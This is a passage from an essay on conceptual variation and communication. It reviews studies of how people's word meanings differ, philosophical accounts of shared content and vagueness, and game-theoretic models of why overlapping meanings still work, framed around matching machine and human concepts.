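On every question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses averaged about two-thirds almost regardless of the actual level of agreement, and rose only when it was above about 80%. Lupyan and colleagues report that the people who thought a seal was more like a whale expected 75% of others to agree, when only 44% did.

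Marti and colleagues emphasize that people thought they were in the majority even when almost no one agreed with them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If people contradict themselves 12% of the time because they occasionally press the wrong button, about 6% of all answers are slips. On a question that almost everyone answers the same way, many of the dissenting answers could then come from people who meant to give the usual answer and rightly expected others to give it. Slips can't explain the seal question, where nearly half of the participants dissented.

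In an earlier study, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) found the same overconfidence with quite different questions. They had 104 people sort phrases under pairs of opposites, deciding, for example, whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. Most participants expected most others to agree with them, and the second most common guess was that everyone would.

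### Do the answers show what people mean?

People can talk about finches without deciding whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, so their answers to such questions, even if consistent, may have little to do with how they use the word. The 2019 study is less open to this objection because its participants decided whether a word applied to something, which is a judgment about the word's extension. It found about five variants for each of 20 words, including "day", "friend" and "justice". But the study deliberately used phrases that would divide people, so its result is closer to an upper limit on disagreement than to a typical level.

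Better evidence about actual use comes from a question in an official American survey: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, describe what Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad found in 2000 when they asked respondents how they had understood it. About half had counted only puffs they inhaled, while the others had counted all puffs. For 23%, only finished cigarettes counted, but for 54% a single puff was enough. People also differed on whether hand-rolled, clove and marijuana cigarettes count. Two people with the same smoking history could therefore give different answers. Across 37 concepts that the researchers studied this way, only 51% of respondents chose the most popular interpretation.

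Another objection is that similarity depends on which features one compares. A seal is like a whale in being a mammal and like a penguin in living in cold water. Two people who know the same facts about seals can still choose differently because one thinks of biology and the other of habitat. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity works this way, but reply that different answers still reveal some underlying difference.

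Duan and Lupyan asked people questions such as whether a cow is more like a caribou, another mammal, or a rooster, another farm animal. Most participants relied heavily on biological class, but a second group relied on it much less. In a further experiment with 80 people, those who favoured biological class for animals also tended to favour category for objects, judging a train to be more like a motorcycle than like a platform. The correlation was 0.33, so either preference predicts only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

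Part of the apparent disagreement about "seal" therefore comes from differences in how people compare things in general. Duan and Lupyan treat these as differences in how people organise meanings, but they could equally be differences in how people interpret the question "Which is more similar?"

### Different meanings or different beliefs?

In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the senior author of the 2023 study, puts the chance that two people share a concept of a penguin at about 12%. She explains that people disagree on whether penguins are heavy, "presumably because they haven't lifted a penguin". This seems to be a disagreement about penguins rather than about the word, since both people would point to the same birds at the zoo and could settle the matter by weighing one. Two people who disagree about whether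 a 17-year-old is an adult could not settle it by measurement, because they already know how old he is.

Some theories of meaning don't cleanly separate what a word means from what people believe about the thing it names. Marti and colleagues point out that, on several accounts of concepts, a word's meaning depends on the features people attach to it and on its links to other words. Believing that penguins are heavy would then be part of what someone means by "penguin". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp line between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. If he was right, there is also no sharp line between changing one's mind about penguins and changing what one means by the word.

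*Avoiding Conflict*, a 2021 paper on how speakers coordinate without sharing concepts, describes the view that differences in specialist knowledge can become differences in knowledge of words. In an example from Martí and colleagues (2019), toxicologists' training leads them to call anything that could cause harm a "hazard", including water, since it is possible to drink too much of it. Most other people use the word only for things that are likely to cause harm, so they apply it to fewer things.

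For the apple sorter, the distinction is useful in practice even if it isn't sharp. A person and a machine that call the same apples "soft" agree on the word's extension. But if the person also believes that soft apples are rotten, the explanation "ripe, because red and soft" will still puzzle them. More examples of soft apples won't help, because they need to learn a fact about apples. Most of the 2023 results could reflect differences in either meaning or belief. The answers about cigarettes and 17-year-olds are much clearer evidence of different meanings.

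### Borderline cases and clear ones

Older research suggests that people disagree mainly about borderline cases. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels with different heights and widths and asked whether each was a cup or a bowl. According to Martí and colleagues' summary, people widely agreed on the extreme shapes but much less on those in between. McCloskey and Glucksberg found the same pattern in other categories in 1978.

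Mismatches in meaning may do little harm if they are limited to uncommon borderline cases. If people disagree only about apples with a pink cheek, and few apples have one, they will agree about nearly every apple they come across. Disagreement about borderline cases may not reflect different concepts either. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, point out that a borderline case can be equally unclear to everyone, so people who share a concept choose different labels when they have to pick one.

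Liu and colleagues tried to separate this kind of ambiguity from real differences between concepts. They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the shape of the mouth. First, 253 people moved sliders to make faces look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible, each starting where the previous person had stopped. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions, including happiness and sadness.

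People disagreed most about the ambiguous faces when judging whether the emotion was positive or negative overall, as the older findings would suggest. But when they rated how happy a face looked, their ratings varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. They agreed more closely on how sad the happy faces looked. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not than on what it is.

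People can differ about clear cases too, but mostly in degree. If one person gives a smiling face 0.8 for happiness and another gives it 0.95, both will call it happy. This difference would hardly matter to someone who reads only the word, though it could matter to someone who reads the number. Caution is also needed because Liu and colleagues report no repeat ratings, so some of the variation may come from people rating inconsistently, and because, among the faces designed to look happy, those with the highest ratings produced less disagreement.

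What people mean by a word also depends partly on their native language. *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* compares how strongly native English speakers and native Chinese speakers proficient in English associate other words with 42 common English nouns. There was strong evidence that the two groups differed on nearly 95% of the nouns. About 69% of the nouns had more than one distinct concept among the participants, and for about 64% of these, the division was related to native language. Nearly a third of the nouns had a single concept, whereas Marti and colleagues found several for every word they tested, so the number of concepts found evidently depends on how they are counted.

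### From difference to harmlessness

Premise 1 is true. People mean different things by the same word, whether the word is ordinary or contested. Speakers of the same language give consistently different answers about seals and count cigarettes differently in surveys. They differ similarly over probability words such as "likely". The size of these differences is still uncertain, which matters if agreement between people is the standard for judging machines.

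The 2023 study by Marti and colleagues isn't enough to support the claim by Marconato and colleagues, because the claim is about communication and the study didn't measure any. Its participants answered questions alone. No one had to describe a seal to somebody else, so the experiments couldn't show whether anyone would have been misunderstood.

The differences are also considerable on the study's own measure, since two random people had at most a one-in-three chance of sharing a concept of any given politician. Marti and colleagues write that such differences "likely interfere with productive political and social discourse", but they didn't observe any debates, so this is as untested as the optimistic view. Their finding about expectations is still worrying, because people who assume that others share their meaning have little reason to ask what a word means.

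Lupyan and colleagues, who include three of the 2023 study's four authors, leave three possibilities open: the differences may have no effect on everyday conversation, people may quickly repair or work around them, or serious misunderstandings may be more common than anyone realises.

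## What counts as successful communication

Premise 2 states that people communicate successfully although they mean different things by the same words. Whether it is true depends on what success is. Suppose someone asks for a red apple, and a friend with a slightly broader idea of red hands over a scarlet one. There are three standards for judging the exchange:

- Same thought: the hearer ends up with exactly the thought that the speaker meant to convey.
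- Similar thought: the hearer's thought is close to the speaker's but may differ a little.
- Purpose: the exchange does what the people involved wanted it to do.

The friend had a slightly different request in mind, so the exchange fails by the same-thought standard and succeeds by the other two.

### Frege's letter to Peano

In September 1896 the logician Gottlob Frege wrote to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano about words such as "heap", which have no sharp boundary (quoted in MacFarlane 2020, *Indeterminacy as Indecision*). Frege regarded such words as meaningless for the purposes of logic, because a proper concept either applies or doesn't apply to any given object. But he knew that people use them all the time, and wrote that everyday language does its job if people attach the same thought, "or approximately the same thought", to the same sentence. For this purpose, the separate words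 don't need meanings of their own, provided the whole sentence has one. Drawing conclusions, however, requires a word to occur in two sentences with exactly the same meaning in both.

Suppose a grocer knows that red apples are ripe, and by "red" she means having a redness of at least 0.6. A sorting machine labels apples "red" if their redness is at least 0.5. When an apple with a redness of 0.55 arrives, the grocer reads the label and concludes that the apple is ripe. Her rule and the label are both true under their own definitions of "red", and the definitions are close. Yet she has no grounds for her conclusion, because her rule only covers apples with a redness of at least 0.6.

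Frege's distinction therefore separates how much mismatch people can tolerate when passing on a message from how much they can tolerate when combining messages in an argument. The remark by Marconato and colleagues that slight differences rarely affect communication is most plausible for single messages. But an explanation such as "ripe, because red and soft" is a small argument, and readers will combine it with what they already believe about red apples.

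But Frege asked for more than inference needs. MacFarlane points out that, under Frege's rule, nobody could even conclude that a bald actor is bald. Economics, biology and arguably physics use words without sharp boundaries, and logic is still useful there. A vague word can support an inference if it keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. The grocer's conclusion would follow wherever the line for "red" was, even if nobody knew where, as long as it was in the same place in her rule and on the label.

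### The test tubes

MacFarlane tests Frege's remark about everyday language with an example in which a chemist and her assistant are looking at eleven test tubes, labelled A to K in order of height from 25 cm down to 10 cm. The chemist says, "The tall test tube contains hydrofluoric acid." Her phrase is appropriate only if exactly one tube counts as tall, and that tube must be the tallest, so the assistant can work out that she means tube A. Even if they disagree about where "tall" begins, he can grasp exactly the thought she meant to convey. So even the strictest standard allows some mismatch in what two people mean by a word, when the rest of the sentence makes up for it.

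Then MacFarlane changes the sentence to "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." The assistant seems to understand this too, whereas a made-up word like "snurg" would baffle him. But now the cut-off for "tall" affects what she has told him. If it is 24 cm, the acid must be in at least one of the very tallest tubes, but if it is 21 cm, the acid could be in a 22 cm tube and nowhere else. The assistant can't tell which cut-off she means, and she probably never chose one. She doesn't seem to convey to him any single truth condition, meaning the circumstances in which her sentence would be true.

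Philosophers known as epistemicists hold that a community's use of "tall" gives the word a sharp cut-off that nobody can discover. The chemist and her assistant could then share a meaning without knowing exactly where the cut-off is. MacFarlane replies that the community leaves much of the choice to the speaker. In an earlier paper, *Vagueness as Indecision*, he imagines eleven apples of different sizes on a table. Someone who asks for "the large one" will get the biggest apple, and someone who asks for "the four large ones" will get the biggest four. Both requests are legitimate, so the general meaning of "large" can't have fixed the cut-off.

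Replacing sharp cut-offs with degrees, like the values from 0 to 1 in the earlier definition of a concept, makes the problem worse, because a hearer who can't identify the speaker's cut-off has even less chance of identifying her degrees. There are only four ways to divide two objects into tall and not tall, but infinitely many ways to assign them degrees of tallness.

The similar-thought standard works if the chemist has a cut-off for "tall" in mind, since the assistant's idea of "tall" is probably close to hers. If she has no cut-off, there is no definite thought for his to resemble. The purpose standard is simpler to apply. If she wanted him to be careful and he puts on gloves before touching any of the taller tubes, the warning has worked.

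The puzzle can arise without vagueness. In an example from the philosopher Jeffrey King, someone watching a group of surfers says, "Those guys are good." The speaker may not have decided whether a surfer at the edge of the group is one of "those guys", and the listener doesn't need to know. King calls this "felicitous underspecification", which means that the speaker harmlessly leaves open something the sentence needs in order to be definitely true or false.

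### MacFarlane's answer and Buchanan's reply

MacFarlane keeps the requirement that the speaker and hearer grasp the same thing, but changes what that thing is. In his view, someone who calls a man tall is partly describing his height and partly proposing where to draw the line for "tall". The content of "Richard is tall" is a set of pairs (w, h), where w is a way the world could be and h is a complete plan of action, which includes a cut-off for "tall":

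{(w, h): Richard's height in w ≥ the cut-off for "tall" in h}.

People who accept the sentence discard every pair that doesn't meet this condition. For example, suppose Richard could be 185 or 190 cm tall, and the cut-off could be 183 or 188 cm.

| | Cut-off 183 cm | Cut-off 188 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Richard is 185 cm | Keep | Discard |
| Richard is 190 cm | Keep | Keep |

The hearer has accepted a link between Richard's height and the cut-off. If she later measures him at 185 cm, she will have to use the lower cut-off. For now she knows neither his height nor the cut-off, since both heights and both cut-offs are still possible.

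When the listener already knows the facts, a statement conveys only a proposal about how to use a word. MacFarlane describes a new worker in an apple-sorting plant who can see each apple's diameter on a grid. When the supervisor points at an 84 mm apple and says, "That's a large one," the worker already knows its size, so he learns only to put apples of 84 mm and above in the crate for large ones.

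MacFarlane finds evidence for this view in how people talk about borderline cases. When people know the exact height of a man who is borderline tall, it sounds natural for them to say "we could count him as tall" but odd to say "he might be tall". This suggests that they are undecided about where to draw the line and don't believe that they are ignorant of where it is. MacFarlane develops the theory in the book *Word and Plan* (2026). Its central example is a man called Abe, who says "Sam is tall" without any definite idea of how tall that is. A listener, Bertha, understands him without assuming that he has a definite height in mind.

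If MacFarlane is right, vague talk can succeed even by the same-thought standard, and Frege's "approximately" is unnecessary for the test tubes. But MacFarlane's account suits people who have left the cut-off open and can settle it together. An apple sorter's cut-off is already fixed at 0.5, so someone who reads its labels can't negotiate the cut-off with it.

Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, argues that plans don't remove the original difficulty. In his example, Chet, a student getting ready for a party, tells his friend Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." Chet could mean every beer they bought, every beer for the guests or every beer in the apartment. If the content of his remark allowed any plan for using "every beer", it would be too weak, because Chet has certainly ruled some plans out. But a content that fit his half-formed plan exactly would be too detailed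 for Tim to recover. For example, Tim might wrongly believe that Chet keeps an emergency supply in the attic, and exclude those beers when he interprets "every beer". His plan would then differ slightly from Chet's, but nobody would say he had misunderstood.

Buchanan concludes that the speaker and hearer may not share any single thing in such cases. Instead, there is a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations. He suggests including only interpretations that would serve the speaker's further aims, such as letting Tim know where to get a beer. This is close to the idea of a tolerance, with limits that depend on the speaker's purpose.

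MacFarlane had already objected to clouds because people build on what they have said. If Chet can't know which interpretation Tim chose, they no longer know what they have agreed on. Buchanan admits that he can't reconcile his view with standard theories of how a conversation builds up shared assumptions, and he thinks this is because those theories are too idealised. Buchanan makes a good case that Tim can understand Chet without recovering one exact content. But MacFarlane's objection still matters in longer conversations, where a later remark may depend on a detail that the two people left open.

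### The case for exactly shared content

The usual view in the philosophy of language is stricter than Buchanan's. On this view, if Anna tells John that grass is green, both take her to have said exactly that. Abreu Zavaleta calls this a standard assumption in *Communication and Variance* and argues against it.

The strongest argument for the assumption is that people agree with, contradict and report one another. Cappelen and Lepore's *Shared Content* (2006) observes that what a sentence can convey varies with the situation, yet speakers in many different situations can use the same sentence to make exactly the same claim. Suppose one politician says that taxes are too high and another denies it the next day in a different city. If the second had only a similar claim in mind, she might have denied something nobody had said. Cappelen and Lepore argued in a 2005 book that if context affected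 the content of every sentence, it would be "a miracle" for speakers in different contexts to agree or disagree. *Some Remarks on Objectivity in Pragmatics* (2015) quotes this passage and objects that their simple picture largely takes for granted what communication consists in.

Cappelen and Lepore's own theory gives each sentence a minimal content that depends very little on context. In *A Tall Tale*, they accept the surprising consequence that even "tall" has the same content everywhere. The chemist and her assistant would therefore share the content that some tall test tubes contain acid, but this doesn't help him decide which tubes to handle carefully. Cappelen and Lepore say that speakers also convey many other things with the same words. The linguist Wedgwood replies that these other things are what people actually communicate in the examples, and that on Cappelen and Lepore's own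 account, speakers don't need to share them perfectly.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in their 1992 book *Holism* that similarity of meaning can't replace identity, because any comparison needs some identical parts. Suppose two people have similar concepts of a seal because they share most of their beliefs about seals, for example that seals eat fish. This counts as a shared belief only if both people have the same concept of fish. If their concepts of fish are only similar too, the explanation has to appeal to further shared beliefs, which raise the same problem.

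Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, concedes that conceptual holism, the view that a concept's content depends on its connections to many others, has such problems in principle, but argues that it can avoid them in practice. Other defenders of similarity look for the identical parts outside the meanings. In the opening example, the person and the machine only had to classify the same 1,000 apples for us to find that they differed on 60, and we didn't have to assume that they shared a concept of red.

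This answers the objection for mismatches between extensions, but people mean more by a word than its extension. As far as anyone knows, the animals with hearts are the same as the animals with kidneys, but "has a heart" and "has a kidney" differ in meaning.

In a 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing concepts by the pattern of distances between them. Two neural networks may respond to different features and still both place red closer to orange than to blue. If all such distances correspond, the networks' concepts are similar in structure, even though no part of one network is identical to a part of the other. But a pattern can sometimes match in more than one way. On a perfectly symmetrical map of colours, red and green could swap places without changing any distances. We then need something outside the map, such as the apples that produce each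 response, to determine which point is red.

### Understanding without a shared language

Donald Davidson went further in his 1986 essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs". The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century play, who says it when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her audience understands her, although nobody else uses the words that way.

To explain this, Davidson distinguished two theories that a hearer has about a speaker's words. The prior theory is what the hearer expects them to mean before the speaker begins. The passing theory is how the hearer interprets them on this occasion. The speaker has expectations about the hearer's prior theory and intends him to arrive at a certain passing theory. Communication requires him to arrive at that passing theory, even if his prior theory wasn't what she expected. Since people work out passing theories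 as they go along, using general knowledge and guesswork, Davidson concluded that they don't need a shared language learned in advance.

He also treated complete agreement as a limit that two speakers approach as they talk, so his account leaves room for approximate understanding. On this view, the differences in premise 1 are compatible with premise 2 as long as people can adjust to each other. Someone who notices that a sorting machine labels yellowish apples "red" can adjust by reading "red" more broadly from then on. But if the machine prints the same label whatever a particular reader expects, the reader has to do all the adjusting.

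### Good enough for current purposes

In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) studied a large collection of casual British conversations. They found that speakers and hearers work together until both believe that the hearer has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer call this the grounding criterion.

Hearers give speakers evidence that they have understood. Continued attention is the weakest kind. A relevant reply, an "uh huh" or a paraphrase is stronger, and repeating the speaker's words exactly is the strongest. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) states that understanding can never be perfect and that how well the hearer needs to understand depends on the purpose. A listener to gossip can miss several details and still enjoy the story. Callers to British directory enquiries, however, repeated the number back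 to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the call useless.

If communication succeeds when understanding is good enough for the task, then the mismatch it can tolerate depends on the task by definition. A mismatch that is small enough for gossip may be too large for a medical instruction. This fits the view of Marconato and colleagues that the largest mismatch allowed is specific to the application. But the criterion also makes part of their argument trivial, because any successful exchange then tolerates whatever mismatches it contains. Experiments are still needed to find out how often people reach that level of understanding, and how large a mismatch they can have when they do.

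People in a conversation can also have different purposes, or disagree about whether they have achieved a shared one. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game. The son thinks he has understood, but the father still has doubts and keeps testing him. Similarly, the manufacturer, the reader of a printed explanation and the person the decision affects may each require a different level of understanding.

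The grounding criterion concerns what people believe about their understanding, and two people can both believe that the hearer has understood when he hasn't. The criterion explains when people stop checking and move on, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the exchange has served its purpose.

### Lucky guesses and unnoticed misunderstandings

In another of MacFarlane's examples, the chemist says, "I want you to clean this test tube," but does nothing to show which one she means. The assistant is afraid to ask, so he guesses and happens to choose the right tube. MacFarlane judges that the chemist gets what she wanted even though communication has failed.

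The exchange succeeds by the purpose standard and even by the same-thought standard, taken literally. The assistant now believes that she wants tube F clean, which is what she meant. But his belief has no connection to her meaning, since he would still have cleaned F if she had meant tube G. If all eleven tubes are equally likely, guessing works about one time in eleven. Each standard therefore also needs to require that the hearer would have got it right if the speaker had meant something else.

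The assistant could also wash all eleven tubes. This would serve her purpose whichever tube she meant, though he still wouldn't know which one it was. So an exchange can reliably serve its purpose without full understanding, with some extra work. That may be enough for an application, but it isn't evidence that two people mean the same thing.

A machine can also be right by luck. If it responds to red stickers, it will label every apple correctly as long as growers put the stickers only on red apples.

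Misunderstandings that nobody notices raise the opposite problem, because the communication seems to have succeeded. In Clark and Schaefer's example, Ann tells Bob, "She's leaving." Ann means that their acquaintance Connie is leaving her job, but Bob might think that Connie is leaving her husband. Suppose they never return to the subject. Both believe that Bob has understood, so they have met the grounding criterion. Whether the remark has served its purpose depends on what Ann wanted. Bob's interpretation works just as well if she was only explaining why Connie seemed distracted, but not if she hoped he would look for a replacement.

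| Case | Same thought | Similar thought | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tall test tube" | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| "Some of the tall test tubes" | Succeeds only if the thought can include a plan, as MacFarlane proposes | Succeeds if the chemist has a cut-off in mind | Succeeds if the assistant is careful enough |
| "This test tube", with a correct guess | Succeeds by luck | Succeeds by luck | Succeeds by luck |
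| "She's leaving", never cleared up | Fails | Fails | Depends on what Ann wanted |

One of the recorded conversations shows how easily luck could have hidden a misunderstanding. A man asked who "evaluates" a property, and the other speaker answered that the building society's surveyor did. The man objected that he had meant the person who decides the asking price. If the surveyor had also set the price, the answer to his question would have been correct, and neither speaker would have had any reason to ask what "evaluates" meant.

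The survey question about smoking 100 cigarettes shows the harm such mismatches can do. A respondent who counts only finished cigarettes answers honestly, and the interviewer records the answer. Both have done what they set out to do, but the resulting statistics combine answers from people who understood the question differently. The relevant purpose for premise 2 is therefore the purpose of the whole application, and somebody has to check whether the exchange served it.

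Marconato and colleagues offer no such check for their observation that people often communicate well. A conversation with a lucky guess or an unnoticed misunderstanding would look successful to the people in it and to anyone listening. Better evidence would come from experiments that record what the speaker meant and then check which object the hearer picks.

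## Why words work when their meanings only overlap

Simple arithmetic shows how a word can be useful to two people who apply it to different things. The standard example comes from the logician Rohit Parikh, who argued in *Vagueness and utility* (1994) that people usually benefit from hearing a vague word even when they draw its boundaries in different places.

### Ann's blue book

Ann, who teaches mathematics, phones her colleague Bob and asks him to bring in her topology book. When Bob asks what it looks like, she says it is blue and then goes to lunch.

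Parikh (2021), in *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games*, adds numbers to the story. Of Ann's 1,000 books, she would call 250 blue and Bob would call 300 blue, but only 225 are in both groups. Without knowing it, they disagree about 100 books: 25 that only Ann would call blue and 75 that only Bob would.

Suppose the topology book is equally likely to be any of the 250 that Ann calls blue. The probability that Bob also calls it blue is then 225/250, or 0.9. He first searches the books he calls blue, in no particular order, and searches the rest only if the book isn't among them.

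In general, let N be the number of books, B the number that Bob calls blue, and p the probability that the right book is among those B. If it is, he looks at about B/2 books on average. If it isn't, he goes through all B in vain and then about half of the rest, which makes B + (N − B)/2, or (N + B)/2. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

p × B/2 + (1 − p) × (N + B)/2 = (N(1 − p) + B)/2.

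Without the hint, he would expect to look at N/2 books. The word therefore helps exactly when p is greater than B/N, the chance that a book picked at random is blue to Bob.

With Parikh's numbers, Bob expects to look at (100 + 300)/2 = 200 books instead of 500. If he and Ann agreed exactly on her 250 blue books, he would expect to look at 125. The mismatch adds 75 books to his expected search, but the word still shortens the search by 80% as much as it would with perfect agreement.

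A word that helps on average can still mislead someone in a particular case. One time in ten, the book is among the 25 that only Ann calls blue. Bob then has to look at an average of 300 + 350 = 650 books, 150 more than if she had not mentioned the colour.

With the same totals, the word would still save Bob a little work if he agreed with Ann on only 76 of her 250 blue books. The fact that people find a word useful is therefore weak evidence that they mean nearly the same thing by it.

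The number of disagreements doesn't determine how many books Bob should expect to search either. If his "blue" covers all 250 of Ann's blue books and 250 others, they disagree about 250 books, and he expects to search 250. If his "blue" covers 100 of Ann's blue books and nothing else, they disagree about only 150 books, but he expects to search 350. The second search is longer because a hearer who uses a word too narrowly often starts by ruling out the right answer.

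Parikh concludes that Ann conveys no proposition to Bob, because they don't share a meaning for "blue", but that she still helps him, which is success by the purpose standard. He connects this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, an activity in which people use words successfully without needing a theory of what the words mean.

Parikh argues that vague words can also be useful in reasoning, where Frege thought they were useless. Nobody stops being a child from one heartbeat to the next, yet childhood ends, so the rules for "child" contradict each other. Suppose childhood is over by the 100th heartbeat. The rules are that heartbeat 1 is in childhood, that if any heartbeat is in childhood then so is the next, and that heartbeat 100 is not. An argument of fewer than 100 lines can't use all of these steps. If it leaves out the step from 50 to 51, for example, we can let childhood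 end at 50. Every rule in the argument is then true, so any conclusion it reaches about something other than childhood is safe.

This justifies short arguments in which a vague word keeps the same meaning throughout. It doesn't apply to the grocer's argument, which has only two steps but still fails because her cut-off for "red" differs from the machine's.

The story of Ann and Bob is also convenient because Bob will recognise the topology book when he opens it. He always finds it eventually, so the mismatch in meaning only delays him. But someone who reads "ripe, because red and soft" and takes "red" in the wrong sense may never discover the mistake.

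### Trying the borderline cases next

Bob can search fewer books if he expects Ann's "blue" to differ from his. In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, the computer scientist Kees van Deemter points out that after the books he calls blue, Bob should try the ones he considers borderline. Parikh had suggested in passing that Bob probably has a larger set of "bluish" books that includes everything either of them calls blue. Suppose this set has 400 books. If the book Ann wants isn't among the 300 Bob calls blue, he goes through those and then about half of the other 100, which makes 350 books instead of 650. His overall average falls from 200 to 170.

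Van Deemter illustrates the idea with a story set in Beijing's Forbidden City. One of the emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond from him, and a dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the emperor takes "tall" to mean taller than average, his men have about 500 people to search, and they can expect to find the diamond after searching 250. But the witness may have used the word more loosely. If the thief is shorter than average, they will search those 500 people without finding it and then about 250 more. With no description, they would have expected to search 500.

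Now suppose the emperor sorts the eunuchs into 100 who are definitely tall, 400 doubtful cases and 500 who are definitely not tall. The thief is equally likely to be in either of the first two groups. If he is definitely tall, the men find him after about 50 searches, and if he is a doubtful case, after about 100 + 200 = 300, so the average is 175. Drawing a single line between tall and not tall would raise the average to 250 if "tall" covered both groups, or to (500 + 100)/2 = 300, by Parikh's formula, if it covered only the 100.

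The method slows the search if the mismatch is of an unexpected kind. Suppose the witness called a short man tall because he was wearing a high hat. The emperor's men then check all 400 borderline cases before they get to the short men. On average, they make 200 more searches than if they had taken everyone outside the tall group in random order. Van Deemter proves that checking borderline cases next shortens the search on average under two conditions: someone described as tall must be more likely to be a borderline case than clearly not tall, and the borderline cases must not outnumber the clear ones. A hearer therefore needs to know roughly how the speaker's meaning is likely to differ from his own.

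The emperor can do better still by lining everyone up by height and starting with the tallest. He then needs no cut-off for "tall", only the assumption that witnesses are more likely to call taller people tall. People who disagree about every cut-off can still agree on this ranking, but agreeing on exact degrees is much harder. When Parikh asked people in Sicily to what degree it was true that a handkerchief is an item of clothing, they gave very different numbers.

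One objection is that Bob could keep a sharp concept of blue and remember that other people draw the line elsewhere. Van Deemter replies that anyone who reasons this way is already treating the word as vague. Either way, the benefit comes from expecting other people's meanings to differ from one's own, and the study of seals and politicians suggests that people often don't expect this.

### When a near miss is nearly as good

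Bob has either the right book or the wrong one, but in many other situations a hearer who is slightly wrong does almost as well as one who is exactly right. In *The Evolution of Vagueness*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2013) gives the example of someone painting a mural who asks for a blue crayon. Any of several blues will do, teal will do less well, and yellow won't do at all.

Game theorists study such situations with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both get the same payoff. In the standard version, they get a payoff only if the action is exactly right. O'Connor uses a version from 2007 in which the payoff falls gradually as the action gets further from the ideal one. If it falls slowly, the players can be inexact and still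 do well.

In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) worked out the best languages for a game in which a sender observes one of infinitely many states and has only a few words to describe it to a receiver. The players lose more the further the receiver's guess is from the observed state. In the best languages, each word has a prototype, or most typical case. The sender uses the word whose prototype is nearest to the observed state, and the receiver guesses that prototype.

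The simplest example has two words for a scale from 0 to 1, such as the colour of an apple from green at 0 to red at 1. Every shade is equally likely, and the loss is the square of the distance between the true shade and the listener's guess. The best boundary between the words is at 0.5, and the best guesses are 0.25 for "green" and 0.75 for "red". Even if speaker and listener agree perfectly on the words, the average loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, because two words can't distinguish every shade.

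To see how much loss a mismatch adds in the same example, suppose the receiver makes the same guesses as before, but the sender has moved the boundary up from 0.5 to 0.5 + e and now calls the apples in between "green". For an apple at 0.5 + x, the loss rises from (0.25 − x)² to (0.25 + x)², an increase of exactly x. An apple right at the old boundary adds no loss, because both guesses are equally far from it. Adding up the increases for all the affected apples gives an extra loss of e²/2, so halving the shift cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

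If e is 0.1, the sender uses the unexpected word for 10% of apples, and the extra loss is 0.005. The extra loss is much higher if the sender uses the unexpected word for a different 10%.

| Apples for which the sender uses the unexpected word | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| The 10% just above the boundary | 0.005 |
| A random 10% | 0.025 |
| The reddest 10% | 0.045 |

The disagreement covers 10% of apples in every row, but the loss in the last row is nine times that in the first. This is probably the best argument for the remark by Marconato and colleagues that slight differences in meaning rarely have major effects. The argument applies when two people draw a boundary in slightly different places, but not when a mismatch is small only because it affects few things.

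What counts as a near miss also depends on what people are doing. O'Connor observes in *Evolving Perceptual Categories* that people can group apples of many shades under "ripe" because biting into any of them is rewarding, even if some are a little riper than ideal. In these games, two states count as similar if the same actions work about equally well in both, however different they are otherwise. But two apples of almost the same shade count as very different if a buyer pays twice as much for one.

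### Would a precise language be better?

The economist Barton Lipman has argued since 1999 that vague words are hard to justify. In the abstract of *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman 2025), he says he does not know the answer to the title's question. He proves in the paper that when speakers and hearers want the same thing, a vague language is never better than a precise one and is usually worse.

In Lipman's model, a speaker's word is precise if she uses it for a definite set of cases. It is vague if she chooses between words partly at random, so that the hearer can only tell which cases are more likely. Mixing several rules for using words at random gives the average of their separate results, so at least one of the rules must do as well as the mixture. The speaker and hearer could adopt that rule instead.

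Lipman answers several obvious defences of vagueness. If "tall" has to mean different things in different contexts, people could agree on a minimum of 15 inches for newborn babies and 6 foot 10 for professional basketball players. If speakers can't measure heights exactly, they could define the word by how tall someone appears. The defence closest to Ann and Bob's situation is that hearers don't know how a particular speaker uses her words. Lipman models this as a hidden signal that influences the speaker's choice of word but has no other importance. He shows that the speaker and hearer could do at least as well if she ignored it.

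Lipman is right that Ann and Bob would be better off with a shared definition, which would reduce Bob's search from 200 books to 125. But he compares the results of languages without counting the effort of agreeing on one. Premise 2 is also more modest, since it doesn't require the differences to be an advantage.

The loss can be tiny, even in Lipman's own example. A speaker has to describe Mr X to someone who will meet him at an airport, using only two words for height. The hearer can see who is taller than whom, and he gets one guess. The best language uses one word for anyone above the median height and the other for anyone below it. The hearer approaches the tallest person if he was given the first word and the shortest if he was given the second. With two other people waiting and all heights from 0 to 1 equally likely, he finds Mr X 58.3% of the time.

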